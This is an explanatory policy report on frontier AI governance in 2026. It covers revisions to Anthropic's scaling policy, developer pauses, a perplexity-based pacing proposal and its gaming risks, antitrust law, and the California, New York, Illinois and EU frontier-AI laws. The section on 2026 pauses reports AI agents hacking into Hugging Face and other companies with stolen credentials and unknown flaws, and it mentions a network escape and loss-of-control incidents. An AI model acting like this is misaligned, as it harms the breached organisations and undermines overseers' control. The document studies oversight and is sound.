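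The promise to pause lasted longer. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company had to wait until the safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals were doing.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models make a strong argument that even the most capable states cannot use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete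 ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish what it finds. Completing these steps would not guarantee that a company could make the recommended argument.

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. The company also promises to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them.

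Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the game's terms, Anthropic refused to promise to accept the payoff of 1. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to prepare for it.

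This is a serious argument, and a company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure does better to announce its conditions in advance. But the condition may rarely be met. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that expires with the lead would provide at most a few months of extra time, and none in a close race. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether its rivals are matching it.

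The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more about the risks it is taking, but places fewer obligations on the company to stop taking them. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

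Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among his reasons to doubt Anthropic because it dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, including supporting California's frontier AI law, using strict biological filters and delaying its Mythos model. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Even if Amodei is right about all of them, they do not oblige Anthropic to stop in the future.

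Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, when it reached version 3.4. One revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. In February, a model would have crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. The new rate must be double both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect.

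This second test is probably harder to meet than February's, since a company's fastest period is normally quicker than its average. Anthropic had called the February test a working version, so it may have moved the threshold because the old one was crude, but it may also have done so because its models were getting close. It did disclose the change more openly than in 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on what changed in the policy, including this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

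According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Its estimate covers a narrower set of abilities than Anthropic's threshold and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also activated part of the policy that month, just before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

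### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a clause about competitors since April 2025. Normally, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that type of risk. It must first confirm that the rival has released such a model, and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

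A rival's conduct triggers OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic's depends on Anthropic's own position in the race. Outsiders can check OpenAI's more easily, because they can see whether a dangerous model is on the market and whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far standards can fall, but not by much. If every developer adopted the same clause, one reckless release would allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above that company's level.

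Google DeepMind's equivalent is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it named no event that would trigger a change and did not promise to announce any change. It reasoned, much as Anthropic did a year later, that one company's protections do little for society if others provide none.

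### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers nonetheless held back several times in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the platform's servers. Later that month Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had broken into another company after a testing firm misconfigured an exercise. In September Google reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

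OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). After the network escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped more of its work for 11 days, and a week into that halt it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

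According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training over the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Axios noted that Anthropic was not stopping altogether.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, announcing that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the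 frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company describes the wait as experimental.

| Action | Cost to the company | Who could verify it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning, and a later start for its largest run | Staff; the public had OpenAI's account | OpenAI restarts when it is satisfied |
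| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days of training and evaluation on its most capable models | Staff; OpenAI signed up its four outside assessors only in November | OpenAI restarts when it is satisfied |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, plus staff time | Staff, and embedded evaluators if they can see the schedule | Anthropic decides in January whether to extend it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Staff, and embedded evaluators if they can see usage records | Anthropic can drop it at any time |

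The pretraining delay is the most expensive of these. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Many of these changes will outlast the delay. Anthropic could resume training in an afternoon, but the clusters and security fixes would be harder to undo, and it would have little reason to undo them.

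Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, WPXI reported, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. One day's trading has many causes, but the rise does not support the idea that investors will always punish a company for slowing down. The company may still lose sales if a rival reaches customers first.

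The public would have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Outsiders can't observe pretraining, and Anthropic announced the delay in the same month training would have started. They could not tell a deliberate postponement from a run that was already late for another reason, such as chips not arriving. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could check the original schedule. METR's November review shows that Anthropic is willing to let outsiders examine internal data, though on terms it agrees to.

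Even public releases can be hard to interpret. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, but Scripps News noted that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The statement and the updates are consistent if an update does not count as a new frontier model, and Anthropic decides what counts.

Under the game's assumed payoffs, these companies would not have paused, so their actual payoffs must have been different. One of OpenAI's models had just broken into another company, so continuing carried legal and reputational risks as well as safety risks. Anthropic acted without a recent incident, but its six-week delay fits within the American companies' usual lead over Chinese models, which Amodei put at no more than 6 to 12 months. The delay is still real restraint because it uses up a substantial part of any lead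 over an American rival, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would hold back a model while falling behind.

### Agreeing to slow down together

If each company will delay only when the others do, they need a way to agree on a limit and check that everyone keeps to it. In 2026, frontier developers signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier. In September, OpenAI said it would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

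Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most specific proposal on 22 November. He suggested that developers measure progress by perplexity and agree not to go beyond a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to Mint's *Explained*, he argued that this was urgent because AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

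To calculate perplexity, a tester runs a model over text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to that average. A log-perplexity of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

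On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects another such change between 0.68 and 0.7. If the pattern held and developers' scores were comparable, a limit just above 0.7 would stop them before that change. But the figures come from text in OpenAI's codebase, which its rivals cannot use to test their models.

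OpenAI's history suggests a bigger problem, which is that a perplexity limit adopted in 2023 would have missed the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning.

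Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could manipulate the score. For example, a developer could build an excellent model that can never produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice a trick that crude, but they would need access to training data and code to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think later training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers without any further fall in perplexity.

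Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is "overhang", the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, and a company that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once. In the game, the reward for releasing alone would grow the longer everyone else kept to the deal. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit progress on pretraining methods. They point out that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang, including a delay before deployment such as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

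They still favour the proposal, because even a flawed common standard would allow more time and the companies could improve it later. But no such standard exists yet. Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), and press reports at the time did not mention any other developer agreeing. OpenAI did take one step alone by publishing its scores, which Pachocki admitted would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

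Any agreement would also have to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A customer could argue that a pact not to train better models is such an agreement. The developers would reply that it is a safety standard, which courts usually judge by weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

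Good intentions would not be enough to protect an AI safety pact from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. An AI pact would limit a hazardous product without restricting prices, but its members would still be arguing that less competition is safer.

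Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by letting an independent body set the limit on technical grounds, or by sharing test results without sharing prices or launch plans. Assurances from federal enforcers would help, but they would not stop private parties from suing for triple damages. It is legally safest for each company to announce its own limits and decide alone whether to keep them, but each is then free to abandon them when a rival pulls ahead. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law, and obeying a limit set by law is not collusion. This is one attraction of the legislation Amodei proposed on 30 November.

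## What the laws in force require

A limit set by law would spare developers the antitrust problem, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have not set one in the laws they have passed for frontier developers. The three states mostly require companies to write down their own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. The European Union also requires companies to reduce the risks their models pose, and its law is the only one of the four that expressly lets a public authority call for a model's removal from the market.

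| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
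| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
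| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | Meet the state's criteria for expertise and independence | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation |
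| California AB 1405 | People and firms that sell certain AI audits | Register, stay independent of the company they audit | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

The state laws count all the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue. A company whose model passes that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

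The states use a narrower idea, catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

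### How California enforces a company's own rules

SB 53 is the clearest example of enforced self-regulation. A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

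A company must by law follow the procedures it puts in its framework, although the state does not choose the thresholds or approve the safeguards. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. If it releases a model without the test, the Attorney General can sue, even if nobody is harmed. If the company had promised only to "consider" outside testing, it could probably skip the test without penalty.

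Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty against a large frontier developer for a missing or inadequate document, a materially false or misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The fines are small for the companies that face them. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A single fine of this size would almost certainly not outweigh the gain from releasing early. The total could be higher if a court found several violations in one launch, but the Act has no rule for counting them.

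SB 53 may have more effect than voluntary commitments because it lets a California court decide whether a company broke its safety framework. Customers, investors and staff can then act on the finding. When British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, nobody had the authority to rule on the accusation.

### When the company weakens the framework first

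Under SB 53, a company that expects to break its framework can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. No official has to approve the change or the justification.

Suppose a framework requires outside testing, and the company deletes that requirement on 1 March. It releases a model without that testing on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could answer that the published version still bound the company, or that leaving the old promise on the website misled the public. The Act does not settle which version applies between the change and its publication. A company can avoid this dispute by publishing the weaker framework the day before it releases the model.

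The law sets only a low minimum for the new framework. The framework must still cover all ten subjects, so the company cannot delete its section on outside testing. But the company can write in that section that it will use outside testers when it considers them useful.

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Even if that promise had been part of its legal framework, the law would not have stopped the company from removing it. OpenAI keeps its Californian obligations in a separate document, so it can leave its more ambitious promises outside the framework that the state enforces.

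A company that makes a material change to its SB 53 framework must announce the change and publish a justification. The published justification still helps outsiders, who could easily have missed Anthropic's 2025 change to its safety levels.

### New York's abandoned ban on unsafe releases

New York nearly enacted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

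Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced the main provisions with a version of California's law, removed the ban, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

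Hochul's objection had some force, because a company deciding whether to launch would have had to guess what a court might later consider unreasonable. But such a ban would also have stopped a company from escaping its duty by rewriting its own policy, a protection the current law lacks.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework and reporting requirements in New York and California as identical. New York is stricter in some other respects. According to the Assembly text of the amendments on the New York State Senate website, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also needs the state's agreement to replace quarterly reports about the risks of internal use, while California lets it choose another reasonable schedule itself. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can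 write further reporting rules.

New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the office may charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The law gives the office no power to reject a filing because the model is dangerous.

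### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has a similar filing requirement and is the first state to make large developers hire an outside auditor. Each year from 2028, the auditor must report on whether the company complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

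An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives more detail on how an audit would work. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it. That text also delays the duty to write a framework until 2028, whereas DLA Piper mentions a later start only for the audits.

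The audit required by Illinois law is more demanding than the one in the White House accord, because the law specifies what the audit must cover and requires some publication. But the auditor cannot hold back a model's release. A yearly audit may also begin months after a launch, when it is most useful for making recommendations for the next launch.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

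The state has since regulated the auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require an audit to develop or deploy a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary. Developers do have one legal reason to use it, because an audit under the state's standards is relevant though not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from a model.

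AB 1405 imposes requirements on AI auditors rather than developers. From 2029, auditors must register before selling a covered AI audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against their own staff for whistleblowing. These rules should make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly firm and call the result independent. However, they take effect a year after the first audits are due in Illinois, and California's main frontier law still doesn't require an audit.

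### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find. Providers must also secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay.

These duties are broad, so the EU added a Code of Practice to explain how companies can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to demonstrate it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

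Under that chapter, a company writes a framework, much as it does in California. The company defines the level of systemic risk it will accept, assesses each model against it, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must give the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. If it rewrites the framework, it has to explain what changed and why.

So a European framework is also partly self-regulation, but weakening it does not remove the company's underlying duty. Suppose a signatory raises the level of biological risk it will accept and then releases a model. In California, the Attorney General would mainly ask whether the company followed its new framework. The Commission could ask whether the company had adequately mitigated the risk, as the Act requires, and could conclude that the new framework was too weak.

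The Commission can then demand documents and information from the company. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's programming interface or source code. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

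The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

None of the American state laws contains such a power. DLA Piper describes them as transparency and reporting laws that do not substantively restrict development or deployment. California's Attorney General might ask a court to halt an unlawful release under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows injunctions. But the state would first have to persuade a judge that the company was breaking the law, and a dangerous release can comply with SB 53.

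The European Commission's powers are also limited. It does not license models, so a company can launch one without waiting for its approval. If the Commission orders a model withdrawn from the European market, the company can still sell it in the United States, and the Commission generally cannot use these powers over a model that a company keeps for its own research. California receives more information about internal use, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and SB 53 gives it no power to stop the use they describe.

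### What the laws require inside a company

No law in the table requires a safety officer with a veto or final decision authority, so a company can comply with all of them even if its safety staff only advise.

The part of SB 53 that bears most directly on release decisions requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. The framework must also describe the governance practices that ensure staff follow it. A company could satisfy both requirements by writing that the chief executive decides after hearing from the safety team.

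If a company wrote its safety officer's veto into its SB 53 framework, an executive who overrode the veto would put the company in breach of the law, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. A cautious board could therefore strengthen its safety officer without new legislation. But the company's lawyers would have a reason to keep the veto out of the framework, or to describe it in a document the law does not cover.

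New York requires a large developer to name three contacts. The first must receive inquiries from the state but need not have any role in decisions about a model, so this person could be a lawyer who does not attend launch reviews.

Illinois audits will provide more information about safety officers' authority, because auditors must assess a company's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could report that a safety officer with a senior title has no power to delay a launch. However, the law does not define how much power is enough, and the company does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

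The EU code is the most specific about how a company is organized. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can satisfy it by giving oversight to a board committee and ownership to executives who run research or products. Support and monitoring can go to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products. Internal or external auditors can provide assurance.

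This arrangement protects the risk officer from one conflict of interest, since the person monitoring a model's risks is not also responsible for releasing it. But the research or product head is still responsible for the risk, and the code does not give the risk officer the power to refuse a release. Signatories must also provide enough staff and money for the work and encourage employees to challenge decisions about systemic risk, though an employee's challenge may not stop a launch.

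### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety officer would normally qualify. An engineer who happened to see an alarming test result might not, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations to the authorities.

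The Act protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover telling a journalist, and it does not clearly cover a warning about a serious but smaller danger, such as a model that could help someone injure 20 people, unless the company has also broken the law.

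SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can grant an injunction against retaliation while the case continues. This is the only injunction SB 53 itself provides for, and it protects the employee's position but does not affect the model.

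Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the Illinois law's additions, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the confidential channels it creates. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which protects those who report illegal conduct and substantial dangers to public safety.

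The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of AI Act violations. It protects people who report inside the company or to the authorities, and sometimes those who disclose to the public, for example when the danger is imminent. This protection depends on the national laws of member states, so a safety officer employed in San Francisco may have trouble using it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

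The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so neither state could have penalised anyone under them by December 2026. New York had opened its registration portal by then. California's SB 53 was in its eleventh month in force when the state sued OpenAI in November, alleging "loss of control" incidents.

Any claim in that case based on SB 53's incident rules would face a difficulty, because the Act counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI has not linked it to any injury. A developer could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report such an event. The state would have a better chance if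 it could show that a company had departed from its framework or misled the public about its safeguards.

The public also has little official information about compliance. California's first reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints are due on 1 January 2027. Officials must combine and anonymise the information, so the reports may show how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

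The Commission had even less time to act, because its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can begin enforcement with a request for information, which must state a purpose and a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending one. Officials can learn a great deal from a request, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law, and the model stays on sale while the company replies.

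### A release over the safety officer's objection

Suppose a large Californian developer plans to release a model worldwide on 1 February 2027. Two weeks earlier, its safety officer sends the chief executive a memo saying that the model's safeguards fail too often and that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The chief executive reads the memo and releases the model anyway.

California's options depend largely on whether the company's framework requires the safety officer's approval. If it does, the company broke SB 53 by overruling the officer, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive after consultation, overruling the officer is lawful in itself, and the state would then examine the company's release report. If the memo recorded the results of an assessment under the framework, the published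 summary should reflect them. A report claiming that the safeguards had worked well could be materially misleading, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

California's Office of Emergency Services could do very little about an internal disagreement. The company would have to file a report only after a critical safety incident, and a disagreement does not count as one.

New York's Attorney General could bring a similar case, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. The state's new office could question the company's named contact, but it could not suspend the release just because it found the memo persuasive.

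In Illinois, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty if the company broke its framework. From 2028, an auditor could read the memo and report that the safety officer lacked the authority to enforce an objection, but by then the model would have been public for at least 11 months.

If the company had released the model in Europe, the Commission could act on the danger itself. It could demand the memo, test the safeguards and ask the company to fix them. If the tests confirmed the officer's concern, it could seek the model's withdrawal, no matter who made the decision under the framework. But the Commission might not know about the memo unless the company or an employee told it, and withdrawing the model would not recover copies of the weights that had already been downloaded or stolen.

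SB 53 would also give the safety officer some protection. A memo to the chief executive can be a protected report because it goes to someone with authority over the officer. If the officer had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, the company could not lawfully fire the officer for writing it. The officer could also send the memo to the Attorney General. A court could order the company to keep the officer on, but SB 53 would not let the court order the model withdrawn because the officer objected to it.

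## Proposals to let a government block a model, and the arguments over them

European officials can seek the withdrawal of a dangerous model, but no American law written for frontier AI gives any official that power. Several proposals from 2026 would give American officials the power to block a model, or something close to it. They differ over which models to cover, who tests them, and what happens when a test is late or inconclusive. These details largely determine whether an official could stop a particular release.

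### The June 2026 executive order

The federal review under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is voluntary and cannot block a model. It relies on a classified test of how well models can hack, which the White House directed officials to develop. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The 30 days of government access come before the developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners", selected organisations that get a model early. The 30 days can therefore end well before the public launch.

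The government's test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that hacked poorly but gave excellent advice on making a pathogen would fall outside the review.

A draft from May allowed a longer access period of up to 90 days, which some industry officials pushed to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House abruptly postponed that draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless calls the signed version the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. Congress could later make the same process mandatory.

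The administration has also limited a model's release without such a law. Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, but the White House refused, according to TheZvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Anthropic complied, so nobody found out whether the White House had the legal authority to refuse. In June, after a further clash over Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government now had the power and willingness to stop a frontier model.

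### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. Once it had enough expertise and staff, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small federal testing centre in the Commerce Department, would test each model and its safeguards and could recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

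Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. But the blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model after a missed deadline might have to wait for its government customers.

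In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint line by line. She argues that "mandatory" in the blueprint comes close to "advisory", because an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in effect a government testing team attached to a disclosure rule. Disclosure would put some pressure on a company, and the blueprint preserves liability for severe harm, but Khan points out that a lawsuit after a catastrophe does not undo it.

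Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) went further in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a heavily funded start-up that trains frontier models before it earns much revenue. The main duties in the state laws would not apply to that company because they depend on revenue.

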